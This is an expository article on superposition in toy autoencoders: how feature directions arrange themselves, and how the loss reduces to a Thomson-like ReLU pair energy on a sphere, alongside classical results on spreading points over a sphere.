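# The Thomson problem and spherical codes as models of how a network places features in superposition

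## The toy autoencoder and its feature directions

In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network tracks, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of a particular person in a text. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and researchers commonly assume that every feature has its own direction in the space of such lists. A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another. When the features outnumber the dimensions, some directions overlap, and measuring along one of them also picks up traces of the others.

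This account is hard to check in a large network because nobody knows in advance what the features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this difficulty by training a very small network on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They could then see in the trained weights where each feature had gone. They also noticed that, under some assumptions, the network's training objective resembles the Thomson problem, the question of how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere.

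### The data, the network and the loss

The input x is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and from here on "feature" means one of these numbers. Independently of the others, each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is active when its value is above zero. The probability p is called the density, and data are sparse when p is small. (Elhage and colleagues use the sparsity, S = 1 − p.) Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for language, since most of what a language model has learned about is absent from most sentences. The paper gives the example of a person of modest public standing, whose name presumably appears less than once in a million tokens, the word fragments that such models process.

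The network is an autoencoder: its training target is its own input, which it has to rebuild after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The squeeze is a multiplication by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. The result, h = Wx, has m coordinates, the hidden dimensions. To get back to n numbers, the network multiplies h by the same matrix turned on its side, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) for each feature, and sets every negative result to zero:

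x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Training adjusts only W and b. For a feature that the network doesn't represent, the bias b can supply the feature's average value as a constant guess. For the features it does represent, a slightly negative bias can cancel small false readings.

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, averaged over inputs, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

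L = average over x of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

In the simplest case, which is also the closest to identical electrons, every feature has the same importance. This shared weight only rescales the loss, so it can be set to 1. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use this form of the model in *Emergent phases of superposition*.

### Feature directions as points

We can also write the squeeze as h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ, where Wᵢ is the i-th column of W. Each column is a list of m numbers, so we can draw it as a point in m-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point, and we can draw the whole matrix as n points. The arrow for Wᵢ is the feature direction of feature i. When feature i is active, it adds xᵢ times Wᵢ to h.

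Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose red, green and blue are represented in only two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), the corners of an equilateral triangle. A dark red (red 1/3, green and blue 0) is then at (1/3, 0), but so is a salmon pink (red 1, green and blue 2/3), so no decoder can tell them apart. If no colour mixes more than two of the three, however, every point in the plane stands for a single colour, so two dimensions are enough for three features that are never all active together.

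How much two features disturb each other depends on the inner product Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is zero for perpendicular directions, positive for directions less than a right angle apart, and negative beyond that. The n-by-n matrix WᵀW, known as the Gram matrix, records all of these numbers, with the squared lengths on its diagonal. A single output, written out, shows what they do:

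x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ).

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls the first term the signal and the sum after it the interference. The sum is what other active features add to the reading of feature i because their directions overlap with Wᵢ. Below, interference means the resulting reconstruction error.

Copying every possible input perfectly would require WᵀW to be the identity matrix. This is impossible when m < n, because the identity has rank n and WᵀW has rank at most m. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe WᵀW as a low-rank approximation of the identity, with the bias offsetting the noise that the approximation introduces. The network can either shrink some columns to almost zero, which drops those features, or keep them and have nonzero inner products between columns. A feature is represented if its column's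 length is well above zero, and the network is in superposition when it represents more than m features. Elhage and colleagues also give an algebraic criterion, that WᵀW is not invertible. But when WᵀW covers all n features, a model that simply drops the surplus also meets this criterion, so counting represented features is the safer test.

The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and this has a useful consequence. Rotate all n points together about the origin, which means replacing W by OW for some rotation matrix O. Then (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW, because OᵀO is the identity. Every length and angle stays as it was, and so do the outputs and the loss. The shape that the points make is therefore all there is to explain, and their position relative to the coordinate axes is arbitrary. Electrons on a sphere have the same freedom. (A ReLU on the hidden layer would remove it, since the axes would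 then matter.)

Neurons that respond to more than one feature do not by themselves prove superposition, although they are commonly misread that way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes two features on two perpendicular axes and rotates them by 45 degrees. Each hidden coordinate then responds to both features, and someone looking at one coordinate at a time would call them polysemantic, the usual word for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. But the feature directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the other.

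### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has n = 2 and m = 1, so the hidden layer is a single number and each feature direction is a point on a line. If W = [1, −1], the two directions are opposites, called an antipodal pair. The hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and with a bias of zero the output is (ReLU(h), ReLU(−h)).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
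| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.6, 0) |
| (0, 0.4) | −0.4 | (−0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the network reproduces the input exactly. The active feature interferes with its partner, but the interference is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. When both features are active, their values partly cancel. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the network returns (0.2, 0), the same output as for the input (0.2, 0). Both features come out too low by the smaller of the two input values, here 0.4.

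The antipodal pair's expected loss depends on how often both features are active at once, which happens with probability p². Each feature's error is then the smaller of two uniform values, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss over both features is p²/3. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0], and set the bias to the average of the second. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal pair has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1 its loss is about 0.003, roughly nine times smaller than the alternative's 0.031. This ratio grows as the data become sparser, because the pair's loss falls with the square of p and the alternative's falls only roughly in proportion to p.

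Without the ReLU, the advantage disappears. Given h = x₁ − x₂, the best linear decoder estimates the first feature as the average plus h/2 and the second as the average minus h/2. At p = 0.1 the average is 0.05, so the decoder reconstructs the input (0.6, 0) as (0.35, −0.25), which underestimates the active feature and gives the inactive one a negative value. For the same example with features that are either 0 or 1, Shi and colleagues find that the best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance at every density, while the share that the ReLU decoder explains tends to one as p shrinks. Losing half the variance of each of two features is the same total loss as dropping one feature, so a linear decoder gains nothing by sharing the dimension. Elhage and colleagues state the general result that a linear version of their network never does better by representing more features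 than it has dimensions.

The weights [1, −1] were chosen by hand here, but training can also produce weights of opposite sign. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, an online notebook, trains this two-feature network and gets opposite signs at p = 0.2 but not on dense data (p = 1). This is one person's demonstration on a thousand data points, but it agrees with an exact calculation by Tom McGrath of DeepMind, published among the comments on the 2022 paper. McGrath solved the expected loss of the network without a bias and found minima resembling the hand-picked weights, though not always equal to them. When the features are dense and both important, there is another solution in which both weights are near 1/√2 with the same sign, and the network cannot tell its two features apart. Opposite directions are thus a response to sparse data, and the ReLU alone does not guarantee them.

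### Feature dimensionality

In the antipodal pair two features share one dimension, and it is natural to say that each has half. Elhage and colleagues extend this bookkeeping to any arrangement with a quantity they call the dimensionality of a feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · Wⱼ)², where uᵢ = Wᵢ/‖Wᵢ‖.

The sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator adds up the squared projections of all the features onto the line through Wᵢ, which is roughly the number of features sharing that line. Each member of an antipodal pair has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A feature perpendicular to all the others has Dᵢ = 1, and a feature that the network has dropped counts as 0. Each corner of the colour triangle has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so the three values add up to 2, the number of dimensions the triangle occupies.

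That last sum reflects a general limit. Shi and colleagues show that Dᵢ is identical to the "feature capacity" that Scherlis and colleagues defined in a separate 2022 paper, and whose total over all features can never exceed m. In this sense, a feature's dimensionality is its share of a fixed capacity, and an arrangement can be recognised by the fractions its features receive.

However, it does not measure error. The squares in the denominator discard the sign of the overlap, which determines whether the ReLU can filter out the interference. Two features with identical directions, W = [1, 1], therefore also get 1/2 each, even though that network confuses them whenever exactly one is active.

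### Why the placement matters

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. Elhage and colleagues do this for safety reasons. They would like to be able to show, for example, that a network will never deliberately deceive, and they think a complete list of its features would be a large step towards showing this. If feature directions didn't overlap, one could build the list by finding a direction, removing it and searching what is left, but removing a direction that overlaps with several others also removes part of them.

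The inner products also matter when people try to change a network. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give the example of activation steering, in which an engineer adds a vector to the hidden layer to strengthen one concept and often shifts other concepts by accident. Features that share directions would produce this effect. Prieto and colleagues say the inner products also matter for editing a model's stored knowledge, for its resistance to maliciously altered inputs, and for training sparse autoencoders, which are now commonly used to extract features from real networks. Overlap between features may also affect performance. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that it accounts for an important part of why larger language models make smaller errors.

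The shapes in a toy network may not recur in a large one. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to carry over but are much less sure about the geometry, some of which they suspect is peculiar to their model. Still, the toy is the only place where we can see the shapes clearly, and there the problem is well posed. It is to find how the network arranges n features in m dimensions at a given density p.

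Training networks one at a time shows where their features go, but not why. Mathematicians and physicists have spent more than a century studying the best ways to spread points over a sphere, and for many numbers of points they know the answer or have a very good candidate. If minimizing the autoencoder's loss is equivalent to one of their problems, those answers should predict where its features go. The two-feature example offers some support, since two electrons on a sphere also settle at opposite ends. But the comparison may fail in other cases, because electrons repel each other at any distance, whereas when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes its interference with any feature whose direction is at least a right angle away.

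## Three classical problems about spreading points on a sphere

If every feature direction has length one, the directions are points on a sphere in m dimensions, and the inner product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. "Spread N points out evenly" can reasonably mean more than one thing on such a sphere, and three versions of the problem have become standard.

### The Thomson, Tammes and spherical-code problems

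The physicist J. J. Thomson posed the oldest version in 1904, while trying to understand how electrons sit inside an atom. Thomson pictured the atom as a ball of positive charge with the electrons embedded in it. The modern problem drops the positive charge and confines the electrons to the surface of a sphere. Two electrons at distance d have energy 1/d in suitable units, and the Thomson problem is to find the arrangement with the lowest total:

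minimise Σ_{i<j} 1/‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ over unit vectors u₁, …, u_N in three dimensions.

The Dutch botanist Pieter Tammes came to a different version in a 1930 dissertation on the pores of pollen grains. The Tammes problem is to push the two closest points as far apart as possible:

maximise min_{i<j} ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖.

The Tammes problem is equivalent to fitting N equal circular caps on the sphere without overlap and making them as large as possible. Its objective depends only on the closest pairs of points, unlike Thomson's energy, which includes a contribution from every pair.

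Coding theorists treat each point as a signal, and want signals far enough apart that a receiver can still tell them apart after some noise. An (m, N, t) spherical code is a set of N points on the unit sphere in m dimensions with

uᵢ · uⱼ ≤ t for every pair i ≠ j.

For unit vectors, ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = 2 − 2uᵢ · uⱼ, so a larger distance means a smaller inner product. Finding the smallest possible t for a given N is therefore the Tammes problem. One can also fix t and look for the largest N, which is the maximum number of directions that fit in the space when no two have an inner product greater than t.

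The same identity turns Coulomb's law into a function of the inner product t, 1/√(2 − 2t). This function grows without limit as two points merge (t = 1), falls to about 0.71 when they are at right angles (t = 0), and is 0.5 when they are opposite (t = −1).

### Inverse-power energies

A single family of energies connects Thomson to Tammes. For an exponent s > 0, let

E_s = Σ_{i<j} 1/‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖^s.

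In three dimensions, the case s = 1 is Thomson's problem. As s grows, short distances count for more, and in the limit only the shortest one matters. To see why, suppose two arrangements of N points have smallest distances a and b, with a < b. The first has energy at least 1/a^s, from its closest pair. The second has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, none closer than b, so its energy is at most N(N − 1)/2 times 1/b^s. The second therefore has lower energy once (b/a)^s exceeds N(N − 1)/2, which happens for every large enough s because b/a > 1.

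For seven points, the smallest distance is about 1.176 in the Thomson solution and 1.257 in the Tammes solution, and there are 21 pairs. By this rough estimate, the Tammes solution has lower energy than the Thomson solution from s = 46 at the latest.

The usual counterpart of Coulomb's law in m dimensions has exponent m − 2, because 1/d^(m−2) is harmonic there, just as 1/d is in three dimensions. "The Thomson problem in m dimensions" can therefore mean the problem with exponent s = 1 or s = m − 2, and the two don't always have the same solution.

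### Known solutions in three dimensions

| N | Thomson solution (smallest angle) | Proof of the Thomson solution | Tammes solution (smallest angle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | opposite points (180°) | elementary | the same |
| 3 | equilateral triangle on a great circle (120°) | elementary | the same |
| 4 | regular tetrahedron (109.5°) | traditional | the same |
| 5 | triangular bipyramid (90°) | computer-assisted, 2013 | two poles and three equatorial points at least 90° apart (90°) |
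| 6 | regular octahedron (90°) | traditional | the same |
| 7 | pentagonal bipyramid (72°) | computer-assisted, 2026 | a pole and two staggered triangles (77.9°) |
| 8 | square antiprism (71.7°) | computer-assisted, 2026 | a flatter square antiprism (74.9°) |
| 12 | regular icosahedron (63.4°) | traditional | the same |

Mathematicians have also proved the Tammes solutions for every N up to 14 and for N = 24, which include all those in the table. Progress on Thomson's problem was slower, and the cases of seven and eight points were solved only in 2026, both with help from AI.

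For eight points, the arrangement with the lowest Coulomb energy is a square antiprism, which consists of two parallel squares, one turned by 45 degrees against the other. Its energy is 19.675, compared with 19.741 for a cube, which becomes the antiprism when one face is twisted by 45 degrees and the height is adjusted. Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere*, proved that every other arrangement has a higher energy. They credit the main ideas of the proof to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and they checked the proof in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a mathematical argument. The proof replaces the Coulomb potential with a polynomial of degree at most twelve, which lies below the potential everywhere and touches it at the four inner products that occur in the antiprism. It then shows that no eight points have a lower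 polynomial energy than the antiprism. Since the two energies agree at the antiprism, no arrangement has a lower Coulomb energy either.

The height of the antiprism depends on the exponent. If the two squares lie at heights h and −h, then h is about 0.560 for s = 1, and setting the side of each square equal to the shortest distance between the squares gives about 0.511 for the Tammes problem. Kryvonos and colleagues also have a computer-assisted proof that some antiprism is best for every exponent s ≥ 0, where s = 0 stands for the logarithmic energy. (Their Lean verification covers s = 0, s = 1 and all sufficiently large s.)

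For seven points, the best arrangement found by numerical searches had long been the pentagonal bipyramid, which has two points at the poles and five spaced evenly around the equator, but such searches can't rule out a better one. Hung Tran of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, announced a proof in late September 2026. WATTBA's *Tien AI-agents leveren in vijftien uur een computerbewijs voor een puzzel* (2026), a Dutch news report, describes how ten agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote it in about fifteen hours, as a Lean file of 17,895 lines. The hard part was finding a lower bound on the energy that exactly equals the bipyramid's energy. Bounds that use only pairs of points fall about 0.4 per cent short, because they also allow lists of distances that no seven points on a sphere can have. Considering three points at a time rules out many of these lists, and the agents handled the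 remaining cases by grouping arrangements according to how close any two points come to being opposite.

Shen (2026), in *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson*, published a second proof in November, also using AI tools. It gives the exact energy,

1/2 + 5√2 + 5√(1 + 2/√5) ≈ 14.453,

which Shen proves to be the minimum in two steps. The first confines every arrangement that could be the minimum to a limited set of arrangements resembling the bipyramid. The second shows that any other arrangement in this set exceeds the energy of the bipyramid by at least a fixed multiple of how far its squared distances differ from those of the bipyramid. An earlier computer search by Kuznetsov and Sahinidis had certified the same solution, but only up to numerical tolerance.

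The Tammes solution for seven points has one point at a pole, three points about 78 degrees away from it, and three more around the opposite pole, turned by 60 degrees so that each fits between two points of the other triangle. In the bipyramid, neighboring points on the equator are only 72 degrees apart, but under Coulomb's law the larger distances between other pairs of points make up for this.

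### Five points

Five points are the best studied example of a solution that changes shape with the force law. The two competing arrangements are the triangular bipyramid and the square pyramid. The bipyramid has two points at the poles and three in an equilateral triangle on the equator. The pyramid has one point at the north pole and four in a square, whose latitude can be adjusted to lower the energy.

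In the bipyramid, one pair of points is at distance 2, three pairs are at √3 and six are at √2, so the Coulomb energy is 1/2 + 3/√3 + 6/√2 ≈ 6.475. The best square pyramid, with its square about 14 degrees south of the equator, has an energy of 6.484, only 0.14 per cent higher. A proof also has to exclude every other arrangement, including those with no symmetry.

*The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem* (Schwartz, 2018; first published in 2013) gave the first proof that the bipyramid is the unique minimum. Schwartz projected the sphere onto a plane and used rotations to fix one point and part of another, which left seven coordinates. Every arrangement that could be best then lies in a seven-dimensional box. A computer program cut the box into smaller boxes and discarded each one once it could show that the box contained no better arrangement or no new one. After about six hours, only a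 tiny region around the bipyramid remained. Schwartz used calculus to show that the energy curves upwards in every direction there, so the region contains a single minimum. The same method worked for s = 2.

At higher exponents, the bipyramid is no longer the minimum. Melnyk, Knop and Smith observed this numerically in 1977, and Schwartz proved it in *Divide and Conquer* (2026). The change occurs at a critical exponent of about 15.048, which lies between 15 and 15 + 25/512. For every positive exponent below it, the bipyramid is the only minimum. At the critical exponent, the bipyramid and one square pyramid are both minima. Just above it, a square pyramid is the only minimum.

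Counting close pairs explains the change. At a high exponent, nearly all the energy comes from the pairs at distance √2. The bipyramid has six of these, and a pyramid whose square lies exactly on the equator has eight, counting the four sides of the square and the four edges up to the pole. Lowering the square by a small height c reduces the pyramid's energy, because the squared length of the four edges to the pole rises from 2 to 2 + 2c, while the squared side of the square falls only from 2 to 2 − 2c², a much smaller change. When s is large, even a small c makes the energy from the edges to the pole negligible, which leaves about four close pairs against the bipyramid's six. At s = 15, the two energies are within about 0.02 per cent of each other, and the lowest-energy pyramid has its square 8 degrees below the equator.

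As s keeps growing, the best arrangement converges to the pyramid with its square on the equator, which is one of many solutions to the Tammes problem for five points. Cohn and Kumar (2006), in *Universally Optimal Distribution of Points on Spheres*, recall a result of Schütte and van der Waerden that five points can never all be more than 90 degrees apart, and that the best arrangements consist of two opposite points and three more on the great circle midway between them. Those three can slide along the circle as long as they stay at least 90 degrees apart, so the solutions form a family that includes both the pyramid and the bipyramid.

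In Schwartz's numerical experiments, the bipyramid remained a local minimum up to an exponent of about 21.1, although it stops being the best arrangement at 15.048. Between those two values, five charges that started near the bipyramid would still settle into it.

### Arrangements that are best under every force law

In the table above, the two solutions coincide for 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 points. In these cases the arrangement is best under a much wider class of energies than the inverse powers. To define the class, write the pair potential as a function f(r) of the squared distance r, which lies between 0 and 4 on the unit sphere. The potential is completely monotonic if

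(−1)^k f^(k)(r) ≥ 0 for every k = 0, 1, 2, …

where f^(k) is the k-th derivative. So f is never negative, it decreases with distance (the points repel each other), it is convex, and the signs of its higher derivatives continue to alternate. All inverse powers of the distance qualify, as do e^(−cr) for c > 0 and the powers (4 − r)^k. Cohn and Kumar call an arrangement universally optimal if no other arrangement of the same number of points has lower energy under any completely monotonic potential. It is enough to check the powers (4 − r)^k, since sums of these with non-negative coefficients approximate every other completely monotonic potential.

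Their main theorem is that every sharp arrangement is universally optimal. An arrangement with q different inner products between distinct points is sharp if every polynomial of degree at most 2q − 1 has the same average over those points as over the whole sphere. Checking this condition doesn't involve any energies.

One can apply the test by hand to the cross polytope, the 2m points where the coordinate axes meet the sphere, which form a square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. Distinct points have inner product −1 or 0, so q = 2 and the averages have to agree up to degree 3. Terms of odd degree average to zero over both the sphere and the cross polytope, because every point comes with its opposite, and so do mixed terms such as x₁x₂. Each square xᵢ² averages 1/m over the sphere and 2/(2m) = 1/m over the cross polytope, so the cross polytope passes. Regular polygons in the plane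 also pass, as do regular simplices, the arrangements of N ≤ m + 1 points that are all equally far apart, such as the triangle and the tetrahedron.

For the simplex there is also a short direct proof, and it requires only that f is decreasing and convex. In a regular simplex of N points, every squared distance equals r₀ = 2N/(N − 1). Draw the tangent line to f at r₀. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so for any arrangement

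f(r) ≥ f(r₀) + f′(r₀)(r − r₀) for every pair.

Now add this up over all N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

energy ≥ N(N − 1) f(r₀) + f′(r₀) [Σ r − N(N − 1) r₀].

The sum of all squared distances is Σ r = 2N² − 2‖Σuᵢ‖², which is at most 2N². Since N(N − 1)r₀ = 2N², the bracket is zero or negative. Since f is decreasing, f′(r₀) is also zero or negative, so the product of the two is at least zero. The energy is therefore at least N(N − 1) f(r₀), which is the energy of the simplex. If f is strictly convex, equality requires all distances to be equal, so the simplex is the only minimum.

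For larger arrangements, it is not enough for the potential to be decreasing and convex. Cohn and Kumar give the example f(r) = r³ − 48r + 128, which is both, but its third derivative has the wrong sign. Under this potential, the icosahedron isn't even a local minimum, and the best arrangement of twelve points puts three at each corner of a tetrahedron. Points can stack like this because the potential stays finite when two of them coincide, whereas under Coulomb's law the energy would be infinite.

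Universal optimality is rare. In three dimensions, a classification by John Leech implies that the only examples are a single point and the five coinciding cases in the table. For eight points, Cohn and Woo conjectured a weaker property, that for every completely monotonic potential the best arrangement is some square antiprism, whose height depends on the potential. Kryvonos and colleagues disproved this by constructing a potential for which a slightly deformed antiprism is better than every true one.

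### Searches in higher dimensions

The known universal optima in higher dimensions include 240 points in eight dimensions and 196,560 in twenty-four. Ballinger, Blekherman and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental Study of Energy-Minimizing Point Configurations on Spheres*, investigated whether so few are known because universal optima are rare or because mathematicians lacked the tools to find more. They considered up to 64 points in four or more dimensions. Any new universal optimum in m dimensions needs at least 2m + 1 points, which left 812 combinations of m and the number of points N. For each combination, they placed the points at random and moved them to reduce the energy, with exponent m − 2, until they reached a local minimum. They repeated this at least 1,000 times per combination.

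Ballinger and colleagues then checked whether the best arrangements they had found were in equilibrium under every force law, as a universal optimum must be. Most were not. They found 58 new arrangements of at most 64 points that were, but for 56 of these they also found a completely monotonic potential under which some other arrangement does better. The other two have 40 points in ten dimensions and 64 points in fourteen. For each potential (4 − r)^k with k from 1 to 25, 1,000 trials found nothing better than either one. Ballinger and colleagues conjecture that both are universally optimal, but had no proof.

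A search of this kind can miss an optimum that few starting positions lead to. The group estimated a 99.99 per cent chance that they had seen every local minimum that attracts at least 2 per cent of random starts, but this estimate does not cover rarer ones. Such optima exist in other settings. When Cohn and Kumar simulated 24 points in four dimensions with s = 2, more than 90 per cent of the runs ended in an arrangement of energy 334.096, although a better one has energy 334. Still, if small universal optima were common and easy to reach, this survey would have found more than two.

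In these results, the best arrangements follow a fairly regular pattern up to the cross polytope (N ≤ 2m). Beyond it the regularity soon disappears, and for most combinations of N and m the group couldn't identify an exact value for the lowest energy.

Much of the order below 2m points comes from arrangements that Ballinger and colleagues call reducible, which split into lower-dimensional arrangements at right angles to one another. The triangular bipyramid, for example, consists of an antipodal pair on one axis and a triangle in the perpendicular plane. The cross polytope splits completely, into m antipodal pairs. Ballinger and colleagues left reducible arrangements out of their table of balanced optima because including them would have made it much longer.

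Optimal solutions to the Tammes problem are reducible when the number of points N lies strictly between m + 1 (the simplex) and 2m (the cross polytope). Cohn and Kumar cite a theorem that an optimal arrangement in this range always splits into N − m orthogonal blocks, where a block of dimension d holds d + 1 points. They use it to prove that no arrangement in this range is universally optimal, because the best way to divide the points among the blocks depends on the potential.

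For six points on the sphere in four dimensions, which of two arrangements has lower energy depends on the potential. One arrangement is two triangles in perpendicular planes, and the other is an antipodal pair and a tetrahedron. Under the potential (4 − r)², where r is the squared distance between two points and each pair is counted in both orders, the triangles have energy 84 and the pair with the tetrahedron has 85.3. Under (4 − r)⁴ the order reverses, with 300 for the triangles and 293.9 for the pair with the tetrahedron. For inverse powers of distance with exponent s, the triangles have lower energy at s = 1 and the pair with the tetrahedron does at s = 3. The two tie at s = 2, which is the exponent m − 2 in dimension m = 4.

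## How the autoencoder's loss becomes an energy between points

The Thomson energy is a sum over pairs of points. The autoencoder's loss is an average over inputs, and it generally doesn't split into a sum over pairs, because many features can be active in one input and the ReLU acts on their combined effect. It does split this way when the data are so sparse that only one feature is active at a time, because each reading error then comes from a single feature.

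### Sorting inputs by the number of active features

A given set of k features is active, with all the others at zero, with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Let L_k be the sum, over all sets of k features, of the average loss on inputs where exactly those features are active. The expected loss is then

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ.

Elhage and colleagues start from this expansion. As p goes to 0, the L₂ term shrinks like p² and the later terms shrink faster, so only the L₀ and L₁ terms remain. With five features and p = 0.01, about 95.1 per cent of inputs have no active feature, 4.8 per cent have one, and only 0.1 per cent have two or more.

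The L₀ term does not depend on the directions of the feature vectors, because a zero input makes the hidden layer zero and output i is then ReLU(bᵢ). With equal importances, L₀ is the sum of ReLU(bᵢ)², which penalizes positive biases. Its weight stays near 1 while every other term carries a factor of p, so positive biases have to shrink towards zero along with p. For example, the constant guess for a dropped feature is p/2, which lowers the loss by only p²/4.

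For L₁, suppose that only feature i is active, with value x. The hidden layer is then xWᵢ. Output i should be x and is ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ). Every other output j should be zero and is ReLU((Wᵢ · Wⱼ)x + bⱼ). Adding up the squared errors, with their importances, gives

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ∫₀¹ ReLU((Wᵢ · Wⱼ)x + bⱼ)² dx.

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum the feature benefit, since it falls when the network represents a feature well, and the second sum the interference. The interference is a sum over pairs of features and depends on W only through inner products. Each pair occurs twice because each feature, when active, disturbs the reading of the other.

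The L₂ term has no such form. If features i and j are both active, the error in a third feature's reading depends on them jointly, and the ReLU prevents us from separating their contributions. The active features also interfere with each other, which causes the antipodal pair's loss of p²/3.

How small p has to be depends on the number of features. In one of their main experiments, Elhage and colleagues used 400 features. At p = 0.01, four of these are active on average, and about 91 per cent of inputs have two or more active. The expansion often works even then, because only features whose directions overlap can interfere with each other. If the directions fall into orthogonal blocks, the outputs of one block depend only on the active features in that block. The total loss is then a sum of separate losses, one per block, and the size of the block replaces n in the expansion. For an antipodal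 pair at p = 0.01, exactly one member is active on 1.98 per cent of inputs and both on 0.01 per cent. Elhage and colleagues likewise note that each feature in their trained networks often interferes with only a few others.

When a feature overlaps with many others that are active at the same time, the loss depends on the weights differently. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyses the same type of autoencoder in the limit of a large number of sparse signals, for data in which all features are interchangeable. In this case, three numbers computed from the weights determine the loss, and the small-scale structure of the weights makes no difference. An energy between individual points therefore describes the opposite extreme, in which features that could interfere with one another are rarely active together.

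### Three assumptions

Even the one-active loss is hard to minimise in full. Liu and colleagues wrote it down for features of unequal frequency but reported that they could not solve for the best W and b. They could tell only that the best solution tends toward lengths near one, small inner products, and slightly negative biases that cancel the remaining interference. Elhage and colleagues simplify the problem with three assumptions.

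They first take all features to be equally important, which makes the points identical. Without this assumption, the two ordered terms for a pair would have different weights, and the pair as a whole would count in proportion to Iᵢ + Iⱼ. (For electric charges of different sizes, the weight would be the product of the charges.)

They also fix the lengths, giving N features directions of length one and the remaining n − N directions of length zero. This puts the N points on a sphere. The network no longer learns how many features to represent or whether to shorten some directions to reduce their interference.

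Under the third assumption, bᵢ = 0, the network can no longer filter out small positive readings. For an inner product t and a negative bias b, the integral in the interference term is (t + b)³/(3t) when t is above −b, and zero otherwise. A negative bias would therefore let directions be somewhat less than a right angle apart without adding interference loss, but it would also lower the readings of active features. With zero bias, ReLU(tx) = x · ReLU(t) for positive x, so every integral contains the factor x², which averages 1/3, and the value of the active feature contributes only this constant factor.

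A represented feature now contributes nothing to the feature benefit sum, and a dropped feature contributes 1/3. What remains is

L₁ = (1/3) [ n − N + Σ_{i≠j} max(0, uᵢ · uⱼ)² ],

where u₁, …, u_N are the unit directions of the represented features. Only the last sum depends on where the points are. It is the ReLU energy, and to first order in p, minimising the loss means minimising this energy.

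Elhage and colleagues made the argument for an active feature with the value 1. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) computed the exact loss for data in which one feature is always active and its value is uniform between 0 and 1. At zero bias, their formula has the same two sums as the single-value formula and differs only by a constant factor, so using a single value does not change the problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states the reduced problem in the same form.

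The two-feature example agrees with this result. The antipodal pair has n = N = 2 and an inner product of −1, so its first-order loss is zero, and the exact loss, p²/3, has no term linear in p. Dropping one feature gives n − N = 1 and a first-order loss of p/3, which matches the linear term of the exact loss, p/3 − p²/4.

### The ReLU potential and Coulomb's law

Elhage and colleagues call this a generalised Thomson problem with a "slightly unusual energy function". The two pair potentials are indeed quite different:

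| Angle | Inner product t | ReLU: max(0, t)² | Coulomb: 1/√(2 − 2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1.307 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.309 | 0.095 | 0.851 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0 | 0.577 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both potentials fall as the points move apart, but the ReLU potential is finite when they coincide. Two features with the same direction add 2 to the energy, because the sum counts the pair in both orders, whereas dropping one of them would add 1. Sharing a direction is therefore a bad solution but a possible one, whereas two electrons can't share a point because their energy would be infinite.

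The forces also differ at short range, where Coulomb's force grows without limit and the force from the ReLU potential falls to zero. At an angle θ below 90 degrees, the ReLU potential is cos²θ, so the force that increases the angle is proportional to sin 2θ and is strongest at 45 degrees. Two directions that coincide exactly don't push each other apart, but any small difference between them is enough to start the separation.

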